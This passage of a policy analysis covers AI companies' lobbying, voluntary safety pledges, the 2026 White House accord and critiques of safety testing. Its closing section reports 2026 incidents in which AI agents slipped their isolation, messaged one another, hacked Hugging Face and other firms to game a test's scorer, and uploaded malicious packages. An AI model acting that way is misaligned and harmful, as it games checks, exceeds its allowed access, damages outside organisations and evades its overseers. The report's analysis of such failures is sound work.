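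Amodei asked for more again on 30 November, when he called for compulsory tests by government agencies or evaluators they license, and for a government power to block both a model's release and its use inside the company. He also proposed a legal waiting period before a much more capable model may help build its successors. "No one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies" as a complete solution, he wrote, as quoted in Stanton's *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (2026). 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic CEO阿莫迪将亲推美国AI监管护栏，主张联邦规则作为最低标准* (2026), a Chinese news report, reprints in translation a post in which he admitted that the leaked draft's preemption clause was too broad. He promised that Anthropic would support federal rules that mainly set a minimum, which states could exceed. The Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027, so it should soon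 be possible to compare this promise with what Anthropic's lobbyists ask for.

### Which way the lobbying pushed

Most of these requests were for weaker rules than legislators or outside experts had proposed. OpenAI, Microsoft and Google wanted lighter duties in Europe, while Anthropic wanted a milder SB 1047 and drafted a federal bill weaker than the main one before Congress. The strictest requests, from Altman in 2023 and Amodei in 2026, were made in public, whereas the white paper and the draft bill came out only through a records request and a leak. This contrast looks like safety-washing, although journalists have more reason to publish a leak that embarrasses a company than one that shows it asking privately for what it supports publicly.

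There is therefore little evidence of capture by costly rules. Altman's proposed licensing agency is the clearest possible example, but Congress did not create it and he later turned against government approval. The other laws that these companies supported mostly spare small firms. The evidence for capture by weak rules is much stronger, and the experts in Wei and colleagues' study feared this kind of capture. But an industry can seek weak rules without warning about extinction, as tobacco and oil companies have done for decades.

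Extinction warnings may still help a company indirectly. Hashim describes Anthropic's long-standing plan as leading on AI to get "a seat at the table" in Washington, then using it to argue for adequate policy. If a company known for its warnings offers a weak bill, a busy legislator may assume that even the worried people are satisfied with it. That danger is real, but in October 2026 other people worried about catastrophe recognised that Anthropic's bill was weak and got the company to promise changes. If campaigning about extinction mainly served the companies, those campaigners should have welcomed the draft.

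Opponents of regulation also use the capture argument. *Here's the draft Trump executive order on AI* quotes a leaked order, drafted soon after SB 53 passed, which attributes state laws such as those in California and Colorado to "a fear-based regulatory capture strategy" and calls catastrophic risk "purely speculative". Progressive critics might agree with both phrases, but the order was meant to clear away state regulation, and Colorado's law aimed to stop automated systems from discriminating in decisions about jobs, loans and housing.

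## Voluntary safety promises, from the 2023 commitments to the 2026 White House accord

While AI companies lobbied over what the law should require, they also made voluntary promises to behave safely. The record of these promises now covers more than three years, enough to check whether they bind a company.

### The 2023 commitments to the White House

In July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight commitments to the Biden administration. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. They promised to have people attack their models to find faults, to share information about risks with governments and one another, and to protect their models' weights, the learned numbers that would let a thief run a copy. They also promised to reward outsiders who found security flaws, develop ways to mark AI-made sound and images, and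 publish what their models could and couldn't do. Finally, they promised to research harms to society, including discrimination and loss of privacy, and to develop AI to help with problems such as cancer and climate change.

These promises covered present harms as well as catastrophic ones. But many were vague, and the July version applied only to models more powerful than any already released.

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored all 16 companies on 30 yes-or-no questions drawn from the eight commitments, such as whether a company limits which staff can access a model's weights. The researchers looked for the answers in documents the companies had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers scored every company separately and agreed on 76% of the 480 answers, and the whole team settled the rest.

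The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest at 83%, Anthropic scored 80%, and Apple scored lowest at 13%. The companies did best on marking AI-made content, averaging 92%, but that average includes companies that passed automatically because they make no audio or images. The eight that do make them averaged 84%. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, averaging 17%, and eleven scored zero. Every company had described what its models can do, which companies like to do even without a commitment. None met the researchers' standard for helping the public understand AI.

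The study measured what the companies disclosed, so its average score of about half doesn't show that they broke half of their promises. Only one of the eight commitments was about publishing anything, and a company might protect its model weights well without disclosing how. The average also includes firms such as Adobe and Palantir, which are not leading developers of AI models. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association of leading developers, averaged 74%. However, the scoring was generous. Meta got the point for protecting children because of a partnership with Thorn, a child safety organisation, even though the encryption on Meta's platforms prevents it from detecting child sexual exploitation.

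The study also can't show whether the promises changed anything. The first seven signatories scored higher than the later ones, and Wang and colleagues suspect this is because those companies' practices were already closer to the commitments. They criticize the White House most strongly, for creating no way to monitor the companies or to tell the public what they had done. They warn that a public promise can make a company appear to have taken significant action when it has changed nothing.

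### Safety grades and weakened pledges

The leading developers later published their own safety frameworks, which describe what they will do if a model becomes dangerously capable. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades these frameworks and the companies' other safety practices. For the July 2026 edition, seven outside reviewers judged nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, using evidence up to 3 June. The table shows the overall grades and the grades for two of the areas.

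| Company | Overall | Current harms | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B− | D+ |
| OpenAI | C | C | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | D |
| Meta | D+ | D− | F |
| Z.ai | D− | C− | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | C− | F |
| xAI | F | F | F |
| DeepSeek | F | D− | F |
| Mistral | F | F | F |

No company got a better grade for existential safety than for current harms. Judging by these grades, the companies talk about extinction more than they prepare for it, which is evidence against the view that they take it seriously and neglect everything else.

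The reviewers may be unusually strict on that subject, though. The institute organised the 2023 pause letter, and Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) points out that several reviewers, including Stuart Russell, share the institute's worries about advanced AI. Mistral complained to Axios that the index penalises companies that let customers download models and add their own controls. The five companies that answered the institute's questionnaire also took the top five places. Careful companies may be more willing to answer, or answering may have given the reviewers more to credit.

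The index's grades matter less than its finding that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models approached certain danger limits.

In September 2023, Anthropic promised in its first Responsible Scaling Policy to pause training if its models' abilities got ahead of its safety measures. It retreated from that promise in version 3.0, from February 2026. It argued that if a careful developer stops while others carry on, the least careful ones set the pace and the world may become less safe. OpenAI had made a similar change in April 2025, saying it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to announce any such adjustment publicly.

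This is a serious argument, but Anthropic already had rivals in 2023, and a promise to stop regardless of what others do matters only when others continue. Anthropic should have kept the promise unless its argument is right, in which case it should not have made the promise. A kinder explanation is that Anthropic expected governments to impose rules on everyone before the promise became hard to keep, and they didn't.

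Google also gave competition as a reason for dropping a promise. In February 2025 it removed the ban on weapons work from its 2018 principles. Two senior executives, James Manyika and Demis Hassabis, wrote that there was a global competition for leadership in AI and that democracies should lead. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers found that between 2024 and 2026 several companies that had banned military uses began to seek defence work.

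Companies sometimes keep a promise even when it loses them business. Anthropic lost a Pentagon contract after refusing to allow unrestricted use of its model, because of concerns about autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. But when its chief executive, Dario Amodei, later faced questions about Anthropic's possible role in a military strike that reportedly killed around 120 children, he admitted that he didn't know how the military had used the system. He still maintained that the use had not crossed Anthropic's red lines, because a human had made the final decision. Outsiders have little chance of checking such a claim if even the company's chief executive doesn't know how the system was used.

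By mid-2026 Anthropic and OpenAI had both endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, and Hassabis had said he would support a pause. The Future of Life Institute notes that each attached heavy conditions. Companies in several countries, including China, would have to stop at the same time on terms others could verify, and none offered to pause first. The proposals also did not specify what would trigger a pause or who would decide when to end it.

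### The accord of September 2026

President Trump and six technology executives signed a two-page agreement at the White House on 29 September 2026, after several companies had admitted that their AI agents had broken into other organisations' systems. The agreement is formally titled "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. The executives were Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk, whose company xAI is now part of SpaceX, and Jensen Huang of the chip maker Nvidia. Microsoft and Amazon, which had made the 2023 commitments, did not sign.

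Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes the main terms. Each company agreed to four layers of control:

1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during training and after release. They cover areas such as cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and must ensure that models don't hack into systems "in unintended ways".
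2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment of the controls.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from all of them and makes sure that the company acts.

Big companies already handle their accounts in much this way. But a listed American company must publish its auditor's opinion on its accounts, a regulator oversees the auditors, and shareholders can sue if the figures are false. Under the accord, the auditors report to the company's own board committee, and none of the four layers sends the auditors' findings to a regulator or the public. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who will audit the AI auditors. The question is a good one, even though Avani Desai's firm sells accredited AI audits and would gain from stricter rules about who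 can do them.

The four layers don't mention discrimination, privacy or working conditions, although the 2023 commitments covered bias, privacy and the protection of children. According to NPR's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), Trump did say that the executives would respond to local opposition to data centres by giving money to schools or taking steps to cut energy costs, which would leave neighbours relying on the companies' generosity.

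The accord has no penalties, and it creates no new legal requirements, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). Trump called it "morally binding" and told reporters that the companies "understand that they have to self-police". He compared it to a constitution in remarks reported in *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026). He also suggested that the market would enforce it, saying "If something goes wrong, their companies are at stake" and adding that they would be "policing each other", as quoted in *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026).

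Rivals have a reason to expose one another's failures, but they can't inspect one another's laboratories, and they share an interest in avoiding a scandal that would bring regulation on all of them. Fear of losing the company is also a weak protection against accidents that mostly hurt other people.

The administration added deadlines on 3 December, when its AI task force met the six companies. The task force had adopted a charter in October, according to *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026). The companies agreed to form the internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December, and to have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes a weaker commitment, that each company "will aim" to have its board committee meet by the January date.

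The accord improves on the 2023 commitments by setting dates and having officials meet the companies to ask about progress. Wang and colleagues had recommended that future commitments be precise, suit the companies that make them, and allow public verification. The accord's dates are precise, and five of its six signatories build leading models, but the companies write the minimum standards themselves. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, adds that the pledges remain voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. A company could therefore meet every December deadline before any auditing had taken place.

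### Gebru's response

Timnit Gebru had just won a Right Livelihood Award for her work on the harms and hype of AI when she appeared on the American news programme *Democracy Now!* two days after the signing. She said that Musk, Altman and Amodei were marketing "faulty, unreliable systems" as all-knowing and superintelligent (Democracy Now!, *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight*, 2026). She accused them of lobbying for "self-policing and self-regulation" so that nobody could hold them "liable through existing laws". She thought claims that AI threatens humanity's existence were overblown, and said that "what is actually happening is regulatory capture". *The Real Existential Risk Is AI Company CEOs* (Goodman, 2026) carries the same interview under a line that calls the companies' behaviour "a ploy for regulatory capture".

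She was right about self-policing, since Trump used nearly the same word with approval. Her distrust is also widely shared. The Straits Times cites a September Reuters/Ipsos poll in which 73% of respondents worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm to society.

The charge of capture is harder to judge. The accord has no costly rules that could shut out small competitors, so any capture could only take the form of weak rules. Zuckerberg said the executives had drafted the list of principles, so the companies helped to write their own obligations. In 2025, Brockman and his wife gave $25 million to a political committee that supports Trump. However, Trump needed little persuading. On the day of the signing, he promised neither to limit AI's development nor to support calls for "guardrails", and the vice president praised the administration's preference for working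 with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). A government that an industry has captured is difficult to distinguish from one that already agreed with the industry, and the public gets the same protection in both cases.

The administration's language also supports part of Gebru's complaint about hype. Trump signed an order that day telling federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", so the US government adopted a grander name for the companies' product on the same day it refused to regulate it. But the administration was boasting about the technology while playing down its danger. It was Amodei, a signatory whom Gebru accuses of hype, who told reporters that the technology "has very real risks" and that how to address them was "still under discussion".

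Her remedy is existing liability law, which lets people sue a company whose product injures them. The accord is voluntary, so it can't cancel that right. The Future of Life Institute's index describes a growing number of wrongful-death claims against companies including OpenAI and Google, over chatbots that allegedly encouraged users to harm themselves. The accord might even help some plaintiffs, because if a company writes down its minimum standards and then ignores them, a lawyer can show them to a jury. A company that followed its standards could cite them to argue that it took reasonable care.

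Liability is well suited to the harms that Gebru cares about most, which have an identifiable victim and a company that can pay. Like deterrence, it is useless against extinction, which would leave nobody to sue. It is also slow, and a court case about a suicide in 2025 may end long after the company has withdrawn the model. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, which studies the internet, told NPR that reducing the risks would take robust liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers. That combination seems more sensible than liability alone.

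### Pauses, disclosures and outside assessors

Self-governance constrained a company at least once, when OpenAI stopped training its best models in September 2026. In August, the company had announced that it would halt some of its reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks, Axios reported. Then a research model gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes the company's pause in training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October. Brockman signed the accord during this second pause. OpenAI had also halted the rollout of a new model the day before he signed, and Altman told CNBC that "pacing our progress" sometimes meant not training a model, according to NPR.

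OpenAI paused training without waiting for a rival or for China. That weakens the companies' argument that a pause makes sense only if everybody stops. It also counts against the strongest version of the critics' claim, that companies will always put speed first. But the pause lasted eleven days, far short of the six months that the 2023 letter asked for. OpenAI chose when to stop and when to restart, and it had a practical reason to stop, since a laboratory whose model has escaped needs to fix its containment. Training resumed without live internet access and with a system that can cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. These changes are sensible, and the public knows about them because OpenAI chose to describe them.

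Companies have also disclosed embarrassing incidents. Mascellino recounts that Anthropic reported four cases in which its Claude models got into outside systems without permission, and that Meta and OpenAI reported incidents of their own. Publishing such incidents is better conduct than that of Gebru's former employer, which had asked researchers to strike a positive tone. It is uncertain how voluntary the disclosures were, because California and the EU by then required large developers to report serious incidents, and a company whose model has broken into another firm can't count on that firm to stay silent. Outsiders also can't tell how many incidents the companies did not disclose.

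Outside assessors could help with that. On 15 October 2026 Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, would have access similar to its own employees'. Anthropic can't veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish. A month later OpenAI made agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. According to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

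These terms are much better than those Gebru had at Google, where an executive could order her to withdraw a paper, but the company being assessed still sets them. Anthropic compares METR's staff to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks, but METR, unlike a bank examiner, has no legal power over the company. Much also depends on what counts as confidential. If an assessor found a model unsafe, the company could reasonably want to hide technical details that would help an attacker, but it might also be tempted to hide details that would worry a customer. The agreements would be more reassuring if the assessors reported how often the companies asked for redactions and delays.

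Progressive critics could also point out that none of the four organisations specialises in discrimination or working conditions, so having METR inside Anthropic does little for someone whom an AI system unfairly rejected for a job.

### Constraint, verification and law

One can judge whether a measure is safety-washing by asking whether it requires the company to give up something valuable, whether outsiders can verify it, and whether it prepares for binding law or replaces it. The table applies these questions to the main measures.

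| Measure | Constrains the company at a cost? | Can outsiders verify it? | Prepares for law or replaces it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 commitments | Probably little, since early signatories were already close to compliance | Only from what companies publish | Meant to last until regulation arrived |
| Pledges to pause alone | Yes as first written, much less after the changes | The wording is public, compliance mostly isn't | Neither so far |
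| 2026 accord | Not yet | No | Either, depending on Congress and the president |
| OpenAI's pauses | Yes, for days or weeks | Only from OpenAI's account | Neither so far |
| Incident disclosures | Yes, in reputation | Partly, since affected firms can contradict them | Partly follows laws that already exist |
| Embedded assessors | Some loss of secrecy | Yes, subject to redaction | Could prepare for compulsory inspection |

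The accord does worst at present, and the embedded assessors do best. This comparison is a little unfair to the accord, which is only two months old. It could lead all six signatories to let in assessors with real access, or it could lead them to hire the least demanding auditors.

The question about law is the hardest to answer, because the same promise can have opposite effects under different governments. In 2023 the companies promised to follow their commitments until regulations on the same issues took effect, and Biden issued his executive order three months later. The next administration rescinded the order, but nobody cancelled the commitments, so they outlasted the rules meant to improve on them. In California, by contrast, SB 53 made compulsory what leading companies were already doing voluntarily. Wang and colleagues argue that voluntary measures let companies try different approaches,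 which is useful when legislators don't yet know what works.

The accord's signatories left room for legislation, writing that "over time, it may make sense to codify these steps." Trump has used the agreement as a reason not to regulate, while Amodei called for compulsory testing two months after signing it. The other signatories will have to show whether they agree with Trump or Amodei. Their minimum standards are due on 31 January 2027, in the new Congress's first month. Legislators could then ask to see the standards, and ask any company that says it already follows them why it would object to a law requiring it to do so.

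## Company safety tests judged by the standards of safety engineering

The auditors that the White House accord requires will need a standard for judging AI models. A company could keep all its promises and still test for the wrong things. Khlaaf and West (2025), both of the AI Now Institute, argue in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* that this is already happening. In the most technical form of the safety-washing charge, they accuse AI companies of using the terms of safety engineering, the discipline that decides whether reactors, aircraft and weapons are safe enough to use, while ignoring its methods.

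### How much risk is acceptable

To judge whether a machine is safe enough, people must first decide how much danger is acceptable. *Risk tolerance* is the amount of risk a society or person will accept, and a *risk threshold* is the level above which somebody must act to reduce it. Khlaaf and West take both ideas from Chauncey Starr, an engineer who worked on the Manhattan Project and then on commercial nuclear power, and pioneered the calculation of such risks.

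Starr (1981), in *Risk Criteria for Nuclear Power Plants*, proposed two limits. A plant should expose nobody to more than about a 1 in 10,000 chance of death per year, which he compared to the everyday risks people normally accept. Designers should aim much lower, at about a hundredth of the smallest risk everyone faces from natural hazards. The gap leaves room for errors in the calculations.

If a million people face the same risk, the upper limit allows 1,000,000 ÷ 10,000 = 100 deaths a year. The design target is less clear, because the abstract of Starr's paper gives two figures that don't match. The first is 0.1 deaths a year per million people, or one death in ten years. The second is a personal risk of 1 in 100 million, which comes to 0.01 deaths a year per million people, or one in a century. The comparison with natural hazards fits the first figure if those hazards kill ten people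 in a million each year, and the second if they kill one.

These limits give odd results when applied to AI. The upper limit is a 1 in 10,000 chance of death per person per year, so a chatbot with a billion users could stay within it and kill 100,000 of them a year, which no government would tolerate. But the limit is very strict for extinction. If everyone would die, each person's risk equals the chance of the event, so the limit would rule out anything with more than a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of causing extinction. An estimate of a 10% chance of extinction over thirty years implies an annual risk of about 1 in 285, some 35 times the limit.

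Starr also thought that in a democracy, technical experts should estimate the risks and leave others to choose the threshold. He regarded experts who chose it themselves as a sign of autocracy. Khlaaf and West conclude that AI companies that pick their own thresholds are deciding how many deaths are acceptable, and that this decision belongs to elected representatives and regulators after public debate.

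They are right about that, but the nuclear industry is not as good a model as they suggest. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy* (2025), American regulators licensed reactors for years without directly asking how safe was safe enough. They began work on numerical goals only after the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979. Starr's proposal was one of several, and he made it while working at the Electric Power Research Institute, the electricity industry's research body. It relied heavily on companies' financial interest in protecting their own plants.

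The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission held two workshops in 1981 with industry, public interest groups and universities, and invited public comments, before adopting trial safety goals in 1983. One goal was that reactor accidents should add no more than 0.1% to the risk of accidental death for people living within a mile of a plant. The public therefore had a say in the threshold, but only after companies had built the reactors and one of them had partly melted down.

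### Safety revisionism

Khlaaf and West use "safety revisionism" to mean replacing established safety methods and terms with vaguer ones. Their first example is the word "safety." To an engineer, a system is safe if it doesn't harm its surroundings. AI researchers often mean that a model lacks dangerous abilities or that it follows its makers' intentions, though a debt-collection program could follow its owner's intentions perfectly and still ruin people.

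The second example is the *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular environment. Regulators often use one to decide whether to approve a system. The safety case for a railway signal, for instance, might list the ways it could wrongly show green, estimate how often each would happen, and show that the total falls below a threshold someone else set in advance.

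As Khlaaf and West read it, Google DeepMind's safety framework reverses this process by using the safety case to set the target. They also object to "affirmative cases", in which companies commit to showing that a model will not, among other things, "cause large-scale catastrophe". The companies don't define a catastrophe or say what probability of one would be acceptable.

Engineers in older industries state how often a protective system fails when needed, using grades called "safety integrity levels". A level 1 system fails between 1% and 10% of the time, and a level 4 system no more than once in 10,000 times. A safety engineer would want to know the same failure rate for the system OpenAI can now use to cut off a model's output.

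The third term is *red-teaming*. In cybersecurity, a red team stages an attack to see whether an organisation notices and responds. In AI, testers try to get harmful output from a model, and the developer uses what they find to improve its safeguards. Khlaaf and West think AI red-teaming can't show that a system is safe, because the testers have no particular setting in which to judge the harm and people have repeatedly broken the resulting safeguards.

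Some of this criticism is about vocabulary. A company could avoid that part by renaming its safety case a "risk argument", which would make no one safer. The more serious complaint is that the company itself chooses the target, gathers the evidence and decides whether it has passed.

The accusation against safety organisations is less convincing. Khlaaf and West say that these organisations, like the companies, use fear of extinction and of an arms race with China to speed up the adoption of AI. Some people do cite that fear to argue for faster adoption, but the Future of Life Institute responded to it by asking for a pause.

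### Military use

The paper is mainly about armed forces, partly because military safety standards can set precedents for civilian ones. The US Department of Defense created Task Force Lima to work out how to evaluate general-purpose models for defence. Khlaaf and West complain that it looked at broad capabilities and ended by handing over to a unit for rapid experimentation. They contrast this with aviation, where regulators certify a particular design against requirements for its use rather than vehicles in general. A model's score on puzzles is weak evidence of whether it can identify a military target.

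Their most disturbing example is Israel's use of AI in Gaza. Israeli forces used general-purpose models to transcribe and translate intercepted conversations, despite good evidence that such models were worse at Arabic. The results may then have fed into other systems that recommend targets. Errors accumulate along such a chain. If three steps are each right 90% of the time and fail independently, all three will be right only 73% of the time. Israeli forces also estimated the number of civilians in an area from mobile phone data, which missed people whose phones were off and children without phones.

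This is a strong argument for testing a model in its exact intended use. It is weaker evidence that fear of extinction lowered anyone's standards, since armies fielded unproven technology long before AI. Khlaaf and West themselves mention the "electronic battlefields" of Vietnam. They also write that neural networks can't solve tasks outside their training data. That claim is hard to maintain now that models prove new theorems, though a model that can do so may still mistranslate a phone call.

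### Safety tests that measure capability

People who fear extinction have made a similar charge against their own field. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) asked whether popular tests of AI safety measure anything apart from how capable a model is. Nine of the twelve authors belonged to the Center for AI Safety, which had published the extinction statement a year earlier. One of them, Dan Hendrycks, co-wrote an essay with Eric Schmidt that Khlaaf and West cite as an example of arms-race thinking.

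Ren and colleagues gave each of 26 chat models a single capability score based on 12 tests of general ability, including mathematics and medical questions. They calculated it using principal component analysis, which finds the combination of test results on which the models differ most. The score captured about 71% of the variation in those results. They then correlated it with the models' results on safety tests, where higher results always mean safer behaviour. A correlation of 1 means that the models rank in the same order on capability and on the safety test, 0 means no relation, and −1 means the reverse order.

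| Test | What a high result means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Gives answers that people would prefer | 0.79 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treats groups alike in decisions such as loans | 0.33 |
| Human jailbreaks | Resists tricks for getting harmful output | −0.31 |
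| Sycophancy | Doesn't just repeat the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.88 |

The tests of general ability correlated with one another at about 0.68 on average, and the first three safety tests correlated with capability at least that strongly. Around half of the safety tests had this problem. A company can raise its scores on these tests just by training a larger model, and then advertise the improvement as progress on safety.

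Ren and colleagues call this safetywashing. They say Google DeepMind reported one part of a bias test as a safety measure, although the test's designers had included that part only for comparison. They attribute some safetywashing to companies' public relations, but also blame researchers who describe ordinary work as safety research to please grantmakers.

A test that tracks capability can still measure something useful, since users benefit from a model that repeats fewer falsehoods, but it can't show that the developer did anything extra for safety. The results were most awkward for the researchers' own community, because tests of how well models match human preferences, which many laboratories count as safety work, mostly measured capability, while most of the bias tests didn't. More capable models also flattered users more and showed more knowledge of biological weapons, so a company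 can't assume that a more capable model is safer.

Later studies differ on how closely safety and capability are related. *PropensityBench* (2025) found almost no relation between a model's general capability and its safe behaviour (a correlation of about 0.10). In *LPS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on long computer tasks, more capable models were generally safer, but not reliably safe.

In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) ran four agent-safety tests on up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025 and showed that the choice of test matters a great deal. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, ranked safest out of 18 on a test that measures how much of a harmful task a model completes, perhaps partly because it was too weak to finish the job. It came last at recognising harmless behaviour in R-Judge, in which models read records of what agents did and label them safe or unsafe.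 On R-Judge's main measure, a program that answered "unsafe" every time would have beaten five of the 21 models with valid results.

In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) compared 210 safety tests with the engineering methods that Khlaaf and West defend. They found that 79% relied mainly on pass-or-fail rates. Only 36 distinguished between degrees of harm, and only 14 of those included a principled reason for their grades.

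Most tests also ignore how often each danger comes up. Claude 3 Haiku refused 97.8% of requests about self-harm and a similar share of hateful ones, 95.1%, but hateful requests are nearly three times as common. By Yu and colleagues' method, the model would answer about seven hateful requests in every 100,000 queries, and one about self-harm. An engineer would also want to know how much damage each answer does, which a pass rate doesn't measure.

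### Whether the older methods fit general-purpose models

Developers can reasonably reply that classical safety engineering works best with a defined use and known failure rates, and that general-purpose models have neither. People may use the same model to write poems, diagnose rashes and keep a firm's accounts, and its developer may replace it within months. Testing can only partly make up for this. A tester who sees no failures in 30,000 independent trials can be about 95% confident that the true failure rate is below 1 in 10,000, but only for situations like those in the trials.

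Khlaaf and West would treat this as a reason to restrict the product. They argue that no method can assess "general" safety, so evaluators should examine each use separately. This is feasible for some uses, such as writing code, for which Khlaaf and four co-authors published a hazard analysis framework in 2022. But a review of proposed uses would not cover a person who builds a weapon with a chatbot or a model that escapes its developer's control, since nobody would submit either for approval.

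According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, nobody had a method for calculating the overall risk from ordinary American reactors until 1975. Regulators instead made deliberately pessimistic assumptions about accidents and relied on containment and isolation to protect the public. AI companies also lack failure rates, but that doesn't excuse them from having standards, since they could still be required to contain their models and leave wide margins for error.

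However, when the regulator did adopt numerical goals, it left out sabotage because it had no basis for measuring that risk. A person misusing AI or a model deceiving its testers is more like sabotage than equipment failure. For the dangers that most worry the AI safety community, safety engineering may therefore offer good habits but no ready-made numbers.

Recent safety cases for general-purpose AI only partly meet the objection. Khlaaf and West discuss a 2025 proposal by Ibrahim Habli and colleagues to make general safety arguments easier to verify. Habli and some of the same colleagues also wrote work that Khlaaf and West use to explain the purpose of a safety case, so people who know the older methods evidently think the attempt is worthwhile. Khlaaf and West object that the 2025 proposal still has no concrete risk threshold and leaves "AI advisors" to judge what risk is acceptable.

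A developer can do without the missing failure rates by arguing that a model is unable to cause a specific harm. This argument requires a good test of ability, and it works well for weak models. Once a model is able to cause the harm, the developer has to show how reliably its safeguards work, which requires the missing failure rates.

Khlaaf made her November 2026 comments on extinction claims in an article for which *WIRED* asked ten experts about the real nightmares of AI, according to the AI Now Institute's *Press* page. Assessors using the risk assessment methods she recommended there can't dismiss a danger just because it hasn't happened yet. In 1956, when American regulators had little experience of power reactors, they told Congress that public safety depended first on recognising all possible accidents. A risk assessor may decide that extinction is too unlikely to matter, but would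 need to justify that with an estimate, which by Starr's upper limit would have to be below 1 in 10,000 a year.

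## The 2026 agent break-ins and the dispute on the left

Between July and September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their AI agents had broken into other organisations' computer systems during tests. An agent is a model that uses software tools to work through a long task by itself. Nobody had told these agents to attack outsiders. By mid-September, left-wing magazines were drawing opposite conclusions from the break-ins.

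### What the companies disclosed

The largest break-in began with a cybersecurity test at OpenAI, in which agents had to break into software and retrieve a hidden code. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of these agents discovered a way to exchange messages, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. They sent more than 70,000 messages and files in about five days. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

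The agents were trying to cheat on a test. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), its models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks the agents discussed came from those 198. Some of the tasks were impossible. The agents soon worked out how to produce the hidden codes without breaking into anything, but they expected an automated scorer to check how they had got them. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to find clues about the scorer. The scorer made no such check, so the attack could not have improved their results. METR also found agents that recognised the attack as outside their task and joined it anyway.

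OpenAI was slow to understand what was happening. One of its teams had seen agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet in late May, but the people who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not grasp what this meant. They restarted the tests, and the agents were communicating again by 8 July. OpenAI's monitoring raised the alarm only on 19 July, after agents had also attacked the company's own research systems. Hugging Face had announced the intrusion three days earlier, before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the incident was a publicity stunt. The first accounts also understated the attack, which people had believed involved one or two agents, according to Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026).

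On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had entered three outside systems. On 9 September it added a fourth case, from January, that its first search had missed. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a wider search of about 481 million transcripts, which found no other cases as serious. Meta admitted on 5 August that one of its models had hacked another company. Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) attributes the Anthropic and Meta incidents to configuration errors that connected the models to the internet, whereas OpenAI's agents got out by exploiting a previously unknown flaw.

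Claude's instructions described the tests as a simulation with no internet access, which partly excuses its behavior. But Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) lists both the company's poor security and two faults in the models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to take harmful actions for the sake of a narrow task.

Researchers later found that OpenAI's agents had uploaded some 2,000 malicious packages to RubyGems, a code repository that the software industry relies on. *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers* (Futrelle, 2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed the uploads on 11 September but insisted that they were "benign". Google then confirmed that its Gemini model had entered three companies' systems in May. According to a news report quoted by Willison (2026), the testing firm Irregular ran the test in which this happened and was also involved in similar incidents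 at the other three developers.

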